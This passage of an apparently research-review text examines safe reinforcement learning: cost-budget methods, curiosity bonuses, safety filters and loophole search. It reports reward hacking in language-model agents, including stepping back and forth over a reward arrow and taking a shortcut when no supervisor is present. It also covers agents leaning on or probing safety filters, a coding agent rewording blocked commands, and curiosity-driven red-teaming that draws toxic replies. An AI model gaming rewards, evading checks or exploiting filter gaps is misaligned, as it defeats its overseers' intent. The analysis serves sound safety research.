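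BSPG's final cost is not evidence for the boundary claim, because part of the method would raise cost even if doing so lowered reward, as it could when the limit is not active. Fan and colleagues prove that with exact gradients and suitable step sizes, cost converges to the budget from above or below. The proof doesn't cover the version they trained, which had to estimate both the gradients and the gap between cost and budget.

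CRPO and ESPO are more informative because neither has a term that pulls the agent toward the limit. Both left part of the budget unused in a task where BSPG used more of it and earned more reward. This is evidence against the boundary claim for real learners, although it comes from one task and two methods.

The result is compatible with the theorem, which describes the best permitted policy but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. An agent can get stuck at a local optimum, stop training too early or overestimate its costs. The delivery robot would earn a reward of 6 at a cost of 20 and 7 at a cost of 25. If its training stopped at 20, that would contradict the claim that training ends at the limit, but not the theorem. BSPG's higher reward fits the theorem's prediction that staying below the cost limit lowers the achievable reward. But BSPG also differs from the other methods in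 how it improves reward at a given cost, so its higher cost may explain only part of its advantage.

### ActSafe: optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

All these methods can exceed the budget while they learn. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that aims to stay within the budget in every episode. The algorithm learns a model that predicts the effects of its actions and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then estimates a policy's cost under the least favorable model that fits the data, and the policy's reward under the most favorable one.

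Suppose the budget is 25 and the three models that fit the data so far predict that a policy will cost 18, 22 and 27. ActSafe uses the highest prediction, 27, and rejects the policy, even if its true cost is 22. If more data narrows the predictions to between 21 and 23, ActSafe can use the policy. ActSafe therefore needs less slack as it learns, much as SafeOpt's certified region grows toward the true limit.

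ActSafe works in two stages. It first ignores the task's reward and chooses permitted policies that take it through states where its model's predictions are uncertain. This makes the model more accurate and expands the set of permitted policies. It then maximizes the task's reward. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, ActSafe never exceeds the budget and eventually finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach safely. They assume, among other things, that it starts with at least one safe policy.

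The first tests of ActSafe used two small simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum without letting it rotate too fast, and swinging up a pole mounted on a cart that had to stay near the center. ActSafe incurred no cost in ten training episodes. A version that used only its average prediction did incur costs, as did OPAX, an exploration algorithm with no safety limit. Both ended with a higher reward than ActSafe.

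As and colleagues then used Safety Gym tasks in which the agent saw only camera images, with the usual cost limit of 25. Each run lasted 5 million training steps, starting with a 200,000-step warm-up with no penalty for unsafe behavior. The guarantee does not cover this version of ActSafe, which uses neural networks and approximates the worst case. After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the limit far less than CPO and two other methods. It earned slightly less reward than one of them, LAMBDA, which had much higher costs.

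In one comparison, the result depended a lot on how the algorithm enforced the budget. ActSafe normally uses a logarithmic barrier, which builds in some slack. When As and colleagues replaced the barrier with a Lagrangian method, the agent failed to stay within the budget throughout learning. The barrier version violated the budget much less and earned slightly less reward. Both versions had the same task, budget and warm-up, so reward maximization in general can't explain the difference in their final costs.

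The pendulum experiment is also somewhat relevant to the sampling claim. ActSafe was exploring to gain information, and its trajectories covered the safe region well without leaving it, while OPAX crossed the limit. As and colleagues did not measure whether visits were more common near the edge. In another experiment, they compared ActSafe with a greedy agent that had no information-seeking stage, on three tasks where reward was rare. ActSafe earned far more reward and exceeded the budget only once across the three tasks. This comparison comes close to testing the sampling claim, but it measured reward and violations, not distance from the limit.

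### Enforcing the limit on every sampled model

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a related algorithm, SBSRL. It samples several possible models of the environment and requires a policy to stay within the budget, minus a small margin, on all of them. Unlike ActSafe, which is optimistic about reward, SBSRL estimates reward from the average model.

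ActSafe's first stage only gathers information, while SBSRL maximizes reward but requires each policy to pass through at least a set amount of uncertainty. If the highest-reward policy already meets this requirement, SBSRL does no extra exploration. On the pendulum task, the requirement made little difference in the first episode because maximizing reward already provided enough information. SBSRL then reached a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that explored for the first three or five episodes.

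With high probability, SBSRL's final policy has a reward within ε of the best policy that SBSRL can reach through gradual safe changes and whose cost is at least ξ below the limit. The margin ξ must be larger than ε plus an allowance for the gap between the sampled models and the real environment. More data and more samples can make ξ smaller, but the guarantee never requires the final policy's cost to reach the limit.

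Vignola and colleagues tested three methods that each draw 30 models, with five runs per task. None led to a violation on the pendulum. On the cart and pole, two methods never exceeded the cost limit of 1.5, and the third exceeded it by 0.025 on average, counting the worst evaluation in each run. The reported mean and spread for that method match what a single violating run out of five would produce. Rewards on this task were almost identical, between −275.1 and −274.8. When the team enforced the limit only on the average model, violations occurred in both tasks.

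For larger tasks, including some from Safety Gym, they replaced the sampled models with five neural networks and first trained them on existing data. This version stayed within the budget in every episode of all 25 runs on each task. It also earned more reward than SOOPER, another method designed to stay safe during learning. MBPO, which has a similar design but no pessimism about cost, exceeded the budget in some tasks.

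Vignola and colleagues also varied the number of networks on a cart-and-pole task. Five were enough to keep the agent within the limit, and adding more kept it farther below the same limit but slightly reduced its reward, because each additional network can rule out policies that the others would allow. The theory predicts this trade-off between margin and reward, which lets a designer choose how close to the limit an agent ends up.

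The last test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a target behind a barrier of tires. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the budget of 15 allowed light contact. In each of three runs, the agent started with 25,000 recorded transitions from a safe but mediocre policy and then learned for 75 episodes. It improved on the original policy and stayed within the budget, while a version that used only the average cost prediction had higher costs.

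### What the simulator takes for granted

In all these experiments, someone has already defined the cost correctly. The simulator tracks the position of every hazard and reports each contact. Some agents have to learn to predict the cost, but they learn from accurate reports. The theory by As and colleagues assumes that the cost function is known.

Outside a simulator, designers may leave something out of the cost. If a warehouse robot's cost counts collisions with people but not with shelves, the robot can meet a budget of 25 exactly and still destroy the shelves. Its measured slack would be zero whether or not the warehouse had shelves. Benchmarks can therefore test whether an agent respects a stated limit, but not whether the limit covers everything that matters.

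The agents also can't change how the simulator records costs. A Safety Gym robot, for example, can't edit the program that counts its collisions. Eurisko's rules had access to the code that scored them, and one gained credit for discoveries it hadn't made. An agent with similar access could report a cost of zero whatever it did, and every algorithm described here would treat it as well below its limit. Even the race car controlled only its own driving, while a separate motion-capture system measured the collisions.

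## Experiments with curiosity rewards

Testing the sampling claim requires comparing two learners, only one of which has an exploration bonus. Research on curiosity comes closest to this comparison, because researchers add such a bonus and observe what changes. Most of the experiments use video games, which have many deadly hazards but no cost budgets.

The simplest bonus depends on how many times the agent has visited a state. After n visits, the bonus might be 1/√n. Counting works badly when the agent sees images, because almost every image differs slightly from all the earlier ones. Later methods therefore estimate how familiar a state is from how well a neural network can predict something about it.

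### Two bonuses based on prediction

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, trained a network to predict the result of each action and rewarded the agent for the network's errors:

bonus = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Here φ(sₜ₊₁) is a short numerical description of the next screen, φ̂(sₜ₊₁) is the network's prediction of that description, and η sets the size of the bonus. Predicting every pixel would cause trouble, because an agent watching leaves in a breeze would earn a bonus forever. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained the description on a separate task, which was to work out from two successive screens what action the agent had taken. Leaves don't help with that task, so the description has no reason to include them. With no reward except this bonus, an agent got through a large part of the first level of *Super Mario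 Bros.*

Random network distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced, uses an easier prediction problem. One network, f, starts with random settings and never changes. A second network, f̂, learns to copy f's output on the screens that the agent sees. The bonus for a screen x is the copying error:

bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

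Random network distillation (RND) gives an agent a bonus based on one network's error in predicting the output of a second network, which is random and fixed. The error is small on screens like those the agent has often seen and larger on unfamiliar ones. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game where points are very rare, RND agents averaged 8,152 points. The same training algorithm without the bonus averaged 2,497, and the average human score is 4,753.

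Researchers now use both methods mostly as components of other methods or as baselines. *Never Give Up* combined the RND error with a second measure of novelty that adapts within a single episode. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, still uses RND as a baseline.

### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues found that once their RND agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often kept interacting with things that could kill them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Agents playing *Pitfall!* did similar things. The researchers tentatively suggest that agents do this because dangerous states are hard to reach and so remain rare in their experience. In one recorded episode, the curiosity bonus rose sharply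 when the agent lost a life and when it narrowly escaped an enemy.

The 1/√n bonus shows how this could work. Suppose an agent has tried 2,000 times to stand in a safe doorway, always successfully, and 2,000 times to jump over a skull, with 100 successes. The bonus is now about 0.022 for standing in the doorway and 0.1 for a successful jump. But if failed jumps give no bonus and only 5% succeed, the average bonus per attempt is 0.005, so the doorway is still the better choice. If the agent improves until 90% of its jumps succeed, the average rises to 0.09, about four times the bonus for the doorway, and then shrinks as successful jumps add up. The agent therefore has to become good at surviving a rare danger before the bonus makes it attractive, which may be why the habit appeared in agents that had already mastered much of the game.

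The treatment of death probably mattered too. Burda and colleagues let the agent's expected future bonus continue past the end of a game, because agents explored more rooms that way. Suppose an agent expects 10 units of future bonus if it survives and 8 if it has to start again, and a risky jump adds 1 unit but has a 30% chance of killing it. If death ended the bonus, the risk would reduce the expected bonus by 3 units, more than the jump adds. Because the bonus continues after a restart, the risk reduces it by only 0.6, so the jump is worth making. Death still ended the expected game score, but an agent that had already collected all the points it could reliably get had little score left to lose.

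This is suggestive evidence for the sampling claim, but it comes from watching agents play. Burda and colleagues trained agents with and without the bonus but did not report how much time each kind spent near deadly objects.

### Agents that avoided dying

An earlier study by several of the same researchers suggests the opposite. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments with a prediction-error bonus as the only reward. They also removed the signal that marks the end of an episode, because it can reveal a game's goal. In *Breakout*, for example, an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive.

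Even without that signal, the agents learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In *Breakout*, the pattern of bricks becomes more complicated with each brick the ball removes, while running out of lives brings back the original wall. Agents using Pathak and colleagues' method of describing screens scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, without receiving any reward for scoring.

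The two results are compatible because a near miss keeps the agent in a part of the game it rarely sees, while death sends it back to a part it knows well. A curiosity bonus can therefore draw an agent close to a deadly object and still discourage it from touching the object.

Whether curiosity deters a violation depends on what happens afterward. If a robot would reach an unfamiliar yard by breaking through a fence, curiosity would favor breaking through. Exceeding a cost budget usually doesn't change where the agent is, so curiosity would give it no reason to stay within the budget.

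### The noisy television

Prediction error can also stay high because an outcome is random. Suppose a network predicts coin flips, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every flip, however many flips it has seen. An agent that receives this error as a bonus could watch coin flips forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the example of a TV showing static.

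Burda and colleagues tested the television example in their large-scale study. An agent had to find a goal in a maze of nine rooms. Agents without a curiosity bonus never found it, while agents with one usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed it to a random channel. Agents learned much more slowly, although some eventually reached the goal consistently. Describing screens by what the agent controls did not solve the problem, because the agent controlled the television.

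The problem can also arise without a television. For the RND paper, Burda and colleagues tested a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of the new one, so an agent at the border between two rooms couldn't predict which room it would be in next. It moved back and forth between them and averaged only 400 points. RND avoids this source of error because f always gives the same output for the same screen. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* describes a luckier case in a bowling game, where a curious agent outplayed agents trained on the score. The researchers think the agent was drawn to the scoreboard's unpredictable flashing after a strike.

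The sampling claim depends on where the randomness is. Gusts of wind beside a cliff could keep a curious drone near the edge, but a flickering screen in the middle of a room could keep a curious robot far from any safety limit.

### Searching for toxic replies

Experiments with language models test more directly whether a novelty reward widens a search. Red-teaming means looking for inputs that make a system misbehave. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to write prompts that get toxic replies from another. A classifier scored each reply for toxicity. A red-team model trained only on this score tends to find a few prompts that work and repeat them.

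Their method adds two kinds of reward. An entropy bonus makes the model's output more random, and novelty rewards favor prompts that differ from all earlier ones in wording and meaning. The model maximizes the average of

R(y) − β·D − λ_E·log π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x),

where R(y) is the toxicity score of the reply y, D measures how far the red-team model has moved from its original writing, and π(x) is its probability of writing the prompt x. B₁ is higher when the prompt shares fewer word sequences with earlier prompts, and B₂ is higher when its meaning is less similar to theirs. The λs and β are weights.

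Hong and colleagues compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning, with a version that rewarded varied *replies*, and with two methods that used prompting alone. They ran each method three times. When the task was to continue movie reviews, the curiosity method got about as many toxic replies as ordinary reinforcement learning, but with much more varied prompts. On two models trained to follow instructions, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B, it got more toxic replies than the other methods and used more varied prompts.

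Randomness alone had much less effect. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0, which makes a model's choice of words more random, increased variety, but not to the level the curious model reached at 0.7. The entropy bonus alone also helped only a little. This suggests that keeping a record of earlier prompts, which the novelty rewards require, was an important part of the method.

The team then targeted LLaMA2-7b-chat, which had been trained to avoid toxic replies and had a toxicity rate of 0% in an official test. The curious red-team model had only 137 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as its target, but it found 196 prompts that led to replies classified as toxic. However, the paper's four example replies are polite refusals or confused corrections, which a toxicity classifier rated 51% to 94% likely to be toxic. The classifier may therefore have been wrong about some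 of the 196, and a wider search for high scores can be expected to find such mistakes as well as toxic replies.

The experiment is good evidence that a novelty reward makes a learner probe a classifier more widely, but weaker evidence that such a learner samples near a limit. Hong and colleagues measured variety among prompts whose replies exceeded a toxicity threshold. They did not measure how close the replies came to the threshold, and they also rewarded their model directly for exceeding it.

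### Exploration bonuses in language-model training

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have added a curiosity bonus to language-model training and counted safety violations with and without it. Most work on such bonuses tries to improve mathematical reasoning. *Count Counts* (2025) explains that RND and similar bonuses are hard to apply to language models because their answers vary in length and they have a vast number of possible actions. Most methods therefore encourage randomness instead.

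Some studies examine reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every term added to a reward gives the model something new to exploit. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) use a curiosity bonus that rewards a model for answers to which it assigned a low probability. To guard against reward hacking, they cap the bonus at a fraction of the size of the original reward. If a wrong answer earns −1 and the cap is a quarter of that size, the answer earns at most −0.75, however unlikely it was.

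Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested less careful designs in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*. Their model wrote several answers to each math problem and received a bonus for answers that differed from the others. When the bonus applied to all answers, or only to wrong ones, answers became extremely long and accuracy fell sharply, because the model could increase its bonus by writing more. A length penalty made the answers shorter but left accuracy poor. Giving the bonus only for correct answers worked much better. Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. However, their bonus adds up to the diversity of the finished answer, so it can make one correct answer score higher than another and, if it is large enough, a wrong answer score higher than a correct one.

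Exploration doesn't always lead to this kind of trouble. *DPEPO* (2026), which rewards language-model agents for exploring in diverse ways, reports that the amount of exploration stayed stable during training. In *SAGE* (2025), a model meant to improve search queries had learned to copy them unchanged. Its developers penalized exact copies and prompted it to try alternatives, which they call forced exploration. But exploration can uncover more loopholes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature in their regulatory simulations, the share of known loopholes that the model found fell from 70% to 57%.

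Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, blame reward hacking on too little exploration. They trained language models on text versions of tasks from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In one task, a boat should complete laps of a track, but its reward comes from crossing arrows in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned a reward of about 22 this way, while a hidden score for real progress stayed near zero. Prompts that encouraged exploration did not prevent hacking in a second task, where a shortcut brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present. A small entropy bonus made no difference in either task, and a larger one made the models' output incoherent.

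More exploration might not have solved either problem, because even a model that had tried every route would have had little or no incentive to take the intended one. A larger model that completed laps without this training earned a reward of about 24, barely more than the 22 for stepping back and forth. In the other task, the shortcut earns more than the safe route whenever the supervisor is absent.

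Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, turned a curiosity bonus into a penalty on unfamiliar answers. A language model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model, a network trained to judge answers, picked the one it scored highest. On grade-school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% as the number of answers grew, because the reward model increasingly picked answers it had overrated. Yu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal signals on typical answers, and subtracted its prediction error from each answer's score. With this penalty, accuracy was still 81.1% at 512 answers.

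In this experiment, many of the reward model's worst mistakes were on unfamiliar answers. A curiosity bonus based on the same prediction error would favor those answers, so it might increase reward hacking. Yu and colleagues didn't test such a bonus, and they applied the penalty when choosing among finished answers, not during training.

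## Experiments with filters that replace unsafe actions

A safety filter replaces unsafe actions before they take effect, so it can keep a system safe throughout training, however bad the learner's proposals are. But the learner may never find out which of its proposals were dangerous.

### Two ways to replace an action

Suppose a car is x meters from a wall and moving toward it at speed v, and its brakes can slow it by at most b = 5 m/s². It needs v²/(2b) meters to stop, which is 40 meters at 20 m/s. The states with x ≥ v²/(2b) form the smaller safe set described earlier. Engineers call this set control-invariant because some action (here, full braking) always keeps the car inside it. The filter has to keep the distance to spare, h = x − v²/(2b), from falling below zero.

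Hamilton and colleagues tested two kinds of filter. One, a simplex filter, predicts the result of the proposed action and switches to a backup controller if that result is outside the safe set. For example, it would let a car accelerate 60 meters from a wall as long as the car could still stop afterward, and the backup controller would then brake hard at the last moment.

The other kind of filter makes the smallest change to the action that satisfies a barrier condition. A common condition is dh/dt ≥ −kh, which means the spare distance h can shrink no faster than k times its current value. For the car, this limits acceleration to b(kh/v − 1). At 60 meters and 20 m/s, h is 20 meters, so with k = 0.5 per second the car must already brake at 2.5 m/s². At 40 meters and the same speed, it must brake fully. A barrier filter therefore starts braking earlier and more gently than the first kind.

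Either kind of filter can use a formula for the safe set, worked out in advance, or simulate the backup controller to check that it could still recover. Hamilton and colleagues call the first version explicit and the second implicit.

### What reward does not teach

Suppose the highest safe speed is 10, reward rises with speed, and a filter cuts any faster proposal to 10. Proposals of 10, 20 and 30 then all produce a speed of 10 and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor 10 over 30, even though a speed of 30 would cause a crash without the filter.

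Random variation can even favor unsafe proposals. If the learner's proposals are spread evenly up to 2 units either side of their average, an average of 10 gives a mean speed of only 9.5, because half the proposals are below the limit of 10. With an average of 12, the filter cuts every proposal to 10, so the learner gets more reward by aiming above the limit. A backup controller that brakes hard would weaken this incentive, since each intervention would reduce speed.

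Designers can also subtract a penalty from the reward for each intervention. If the penalty is α times the square of the correction, proposals of 10, 20 and 30 lose 0, 100α and 400α. The learner then has an incentive to propose 10, even though the filter would have prevented the crash.

### Docking a spacecraft with and without the filter

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each combination of task, algorithm, filter and training configuration. They compared five configurations:

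- no filter and no penalty
- no filter, with a penalty for each violation
- a filter and no penalty
- a filter, with a penalty for each intervention
- a filter, with its replacement actions recorded as if the agent had chosen them

They then tested each final policy 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

In the docking tasks, an agent steers a spacecraft that starts 100 to 150 meters from another. It must come within 20 meters and arrive at less than 0.2 m/s. The speed limit falls as the spacecraft approaches, from about 0.41 m/s at 100 meters to 0.24 m/s at 20 meters. Discounting encourages the agent to hurry, because a reward that comes 100 steps later counts for only about a third as much.

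The following results are for agents trained with PPO on the two-dimensional task, with an implicit simplex filter. The last column gives the average number of steps per episode on which the agent broke a speed limit.

| Training configuration | Docked with filter | Docked without filter | Steps over limit without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% | 1 |
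| Filter, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Filter, replacements recorded | 2% | 0% | 90 |

Agents trained with a filter and no penalty docked 92% of the time with the filter but only 34% without it. Hamilton and colleagues call this dependence and say that it can arise only in agents trained with a filter, but their own results make that doubtful. Agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty docked 73% of the time with the filter and 27% without it, and they broke the speed limits about as often as the first group. Neither group was penalized for speeding during training, which seems to explain their poor results better than the filter does.

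Penalizing interventions narrowed the gap to 73% and 46%, but part of the narrowing came from worse performance with the filter. The penalty was also very small. Each intervention reduced the reward by 0.001, while agents trained without a filter lost at least 0.1 for each step over the limit. At 108 interventions per episode, the penalties totaled about 0.11, compared with an average total reward of 1.8.

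In three-dimensional docking, agents given the same small penalty almost never triggered the filter in tests. They docked 89% of the time with the filter and 92% without it, while unpenalized agents docked only 50% of the time with it and 44% without it.

In the pendulum task, agents had to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright. PPO agents trained with a filter scored about 988 out of 1,000 whether the filter was kept or removed after training, and whether or not training penalized interventions. Reward was highest when the pendulum was upright and still, so these agents gained no reward by going near the limit. The exception was the configuration whose training data recorded the filter's replacements and omitted the agent's own unsafe proposals. Its average score fell from 851 with the filter to 307 without it.

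The type of filter also mattered. In two-dimensional docking, unpenalized agents trained with an explicit simplex filter docked almost as often without it (83% of the time) as with it (85%). But without it they broke a speed limit on 155 of an average 230 steps, because they had learned to slow down in time to dock but not to obey the limits on the way. Penalized agents broke a limit about once per episode.

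An explicit barrier filter intervened on about 88% of steps for agents trained without a penalty, and their success rate fell from 96% to 23% when the filter was removed. With a penalty, the rate fell only from 93% to 80%. Barrier filters act early, so a high intervention count doesn't always mean that an agent proposes dangerous actions. Agents trained without a filter but penalized for violations triggered this filter on 17% of steps, yet they broke a limit only about once per episode without it.

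Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter and that the random seed determines which ones do. They base the second conclusion on the large standard deviations in their success rates. But yes-or-no results that average 34% always have a standard deviation of about 0.47, the value they report, whether a few agents always failed or all of them failed often. Differences between seeds are plausible, but checking for them would require success rates for individual agents.

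### How large a penalty has to be

Hamilton and colleagues left the size of the penalty to future work. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) varied it in *Safety Filtering While Training*, using a simulated drone that had to fly a figure-eight. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so following the path perfectly would have broken the limit. The filter planned 20 steps ahead and made the smallest correction that left the drone a safe route.

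The experiments changed ordinary training in three ways. The filter corrected actions during training, the agent received a penalty of α times the squared size of each correction, and every episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe route. The maximum score was 250.

An agent trained without these changes scored only 200 with the filter, compared with 222 when the filter was off. It kept steering out of bounds and the filter kept pushing it back, which made its flight jerky, an effect called chattering. It also broke limits on 83% of its training steps. With all three changes, this fell to 0.22%. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter would always have a solution.

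With an intervention penalty of α = 1, agents scored 214 with the filter and 31 without it. With α = 10, they averaged 211 with or without the filter, so the larger penalty eliminated the average loss from switching it off and lowered the filtered score by less than 2%. Raising α to 100 lowered the score to 202 in both cases. A large enough intervention penalty can thus reduce agents' reliance on the filter much more than the two-dimensional docking result suggests.

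Even so, the agents trained with α = 10 still relied partly on the filter. Their scores varied more than three times as much without it. Agents at every penalty level broke limits when the filter was off, although larger penalties reduced the number of violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the filter after training.

Training with the filter improved the final score only modestly. Agents trained without it, but with a well-chosen penalty for violations, scored 210 once the filter was turned on. The larger benefits were safety during training and faster learning. Agents trained with filtered actions and safe starting states needed about 40% as many steps to reach a score of 200, although each step took several times as long to compute. On a real drone, the α = 1 agents scored 316 out of 375, compared with 312 for agents penalized for violations and 264 for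 agents trained without any changes or penalties.

### When filtered training reaches the best safe policy

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not limit how well an agent can eventually perform, although researchers have often assumed that filters do. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. Here an action is safe if it is certain to keep the system within the largest possible control-invariant set.

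The best value an agent can achieve from state s when the filter is on satisfies

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the state that follows the filtered action. The filter can output every safe action and no others. Choosing the best proposal therefore gives the same result as choosing the best safe action directly, so the best safe policy satisfies the same equation. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, the equation has only one solution, and the two values must be equal. If training brings the agent within ε of the best filtered value, the agent and filter together are within ε of the best safe policy.

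An agent can meet this guarantee and still depend on the filter. In the earlier example, an agent that proposes a speed of 10 and one that proposes 30 perform equally well, because the filter turns both proposals into 10. The theorem covers the agent only when it is paired with the filter.

A penalty for corrections need not lower the best achievable reward either, since the agent can avoid the penalty by proposing the safe action itself. The drone score was probably lower at α = 100 because learning is difficult under a heavy penalty, or because real filters are imperfect.

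A perfect filter is the assumption least likely to hold in practice. According to Oh and colleagues, the standard method for computing one does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions. Their tests used a simulated car with 40 or 72 sensor readings, so they trained a fallback policy and built two approximate filters around it. One used a neural network to estimate whether the current state was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with CPO or with no filter. The other simulated the fallback policy for up to 100 steps to check that the car could reach a stop. It allowed no violations in five runs on each of two tasks, and the agents' final rewards matched or exceeded those of unfiltered agents.

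The simulating filter needs a simulator that matches the real system. It also blocks safe actions that lead to states its fallback policy can't recover from, even if a better policy could. The agent may then miss the best safe policy, because the proof that it finds this policy assumes the filter never blocks a safe action.

A filter for a system with unknown dynamics can guarantee even less. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022) trained a backup policy against the worst model that fitted their data, and changed each proposed action just enough for the backup to recover. Their guarantee holds only with high probability, for a fixed number of steps, and if the real system lies within the model's error bounds. They also point out that if random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, one will eventually push the system out of any bounded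 safe region, whatever the filter does. In simulations of an airplane and a running robot, their filter still prevented every violation, though the robot earned slightly less reward.

### A filter that did most of the work

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to balance a pendulum with as few control updates as possible. At each update, the agent chose a torque and how long to hold it, from 0.05 to 0.40 seconds. If a filter predicted a tilt of more than 8.6 degrees, it replaced the agent's torque with that of a standard backup controller and shortened the interval to 0.05 seconds.

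In one experiment, the agent's interval was fixed at 0.40 seconds and the agent chose only the torque. The filter intervened on 80.6% of steps. The average interval fell to 0.118 seconds, and the backup controller was in effect balancing the pendulum. An agent that could choose its own intervals averaged 0.396 seconds with no interventions.

Each intervention reduced the agent's reward by 100 units, far more than it could gain in a single step, so a missing penalty can't explain the result. The agent with the fixed interval could make quick corrections only by triggering the filter, so it may have had no good alternative. The figure comes from one seed and a deliberately restricted agent, and it isn't typical of the full method.

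An agent can also start to need its filter after training. In another task from the same study, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the filter normally intervened on about 0.04% of steps. When Haroon and colleagues tested the agent on a system with 30% less mass, that share rose to 13.9%.

### Leaning on a filter and searching for its gaps

An agent relies on a filter when it makes unsafe proposals and the filter catches them. It exploits the filter when training moves it toward unsafe proposals that the filter lets through, as when a coding agent rewords a blocked command until it runs. Reward maximization alone can produce either behavior. Reliance shows up as many interventions and poor results once the filter is off, whereas exploitation would show up as more violations with the filter still on, as training concentrated on the filter's mistakes.

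These studies clearly show leaning, which increases the risk from an imperfect filter even without any searching. Suppose a filter misses one unsafe proposal in 10,000, and its misses are independent. Over a million steps, an agent that makes unsafe proposals 80% of the time would get about 80 of them through, compared with about one for an agent that makes them 1% of the time.

None of the studies shows agents searching for gaps in a filter, and in most of them the agents had little reason to. In the car experiments by Oh and colleagues, a violation ended the episode and the agent lost all later reward, so exploiting a flaw in the neural filter would not have helped it. The drone in the experiments by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did have an incentive, because part of the path it was supposed to follow lay outside the permitted area. Yet they recorded no violations in their final simulated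 tests with the filter on. This is some evidence against searching, but their filter had a very accurate model of the drone and may have had few gaps to find. A stronger test would put a known flaw in a filter, let agents earn more reward by exploiting it, and count how often they did so as training went on.

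## Language models trained while loopholes are closed one by one

The simulated regulations by Liu and colleagues test the rerouting claim more systematically than collected anecdotes do. Their collection, SocioHack, has 72 settings. The 32 Historical settings use real regulations without their later fixes. For the 20 Synthetic settings, a language model invented institutions with planted loopholes, and people checked and refined the results. The 20 Fictional settings keep the same rules and loopholes but move them to imaginary worlds, such as a magical academy.

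### One round of training

In each round, the model in training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, writes six strategies for one setting. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, acts as the simulator. It identifies which actions from a fixed list each strategy involves, applies written rules about what those actions cause, and adds up the points. The model in training is given the regulation and the scoring rubric, but not the list of actions or the rules about their effects.

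A strategy that breaks a patch gets a reward of 0. Any other strategy gets η + q, where η is 1 if it beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, and q rises from 0 to 1 with its rank in the group. Suppose the best score so far is 90, two of the six strategies break a patch, and the other four score 100, 80, 50 and 20. With evenly spaced ranks, those four get about 2, 1.17, 0.83 and 0.5. The average over all six is 0.75, so training makes the first three more likely and the other three less likely.

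For every loophole that a strategy successfully exploits in a round, the next prompt includes a patch, which is a sentence forbidding that loophole. Ten rounds produce 60 strategies per setting.

Because q depends only on rank, the reward stays high even when the patches work. If the patches cut the four scores to 10, 8, 5 and 2, the best strategy would still earn 1.5, three times as much as the worst permitted one. Optimization pressure therefore continues after every patch, which makes this a demanding test.

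### How many known loopholes training found

In the Historical settings, the strategies matched 61.25% of the fixes that regulators later adopted (the recall), and 90.85% of the strategies matched at least one fix (the precision). Liu and colleagues compared training with three other searches that produced the same number of strategies without changing the model's weights. The first generated all 60 strategies at once, with no new patches in the prompt. The second, iterated prompting, added patches to a growing list in the prompt, as training did. The third, an evolutionary search, combined and altered high-scoring strategies. The table gives the recall of each method.

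| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large batch of samples | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Iterated prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Iterated prompting did worse than the single batch in two of the three sets, so a list of patches doesn't by itself lead a model to new loopholes. In the Historical set, training with the same kind of list found 18 percentage points more than prompting did. Liu and colleagues conclude that the weight updates keep the model searching in new areas.

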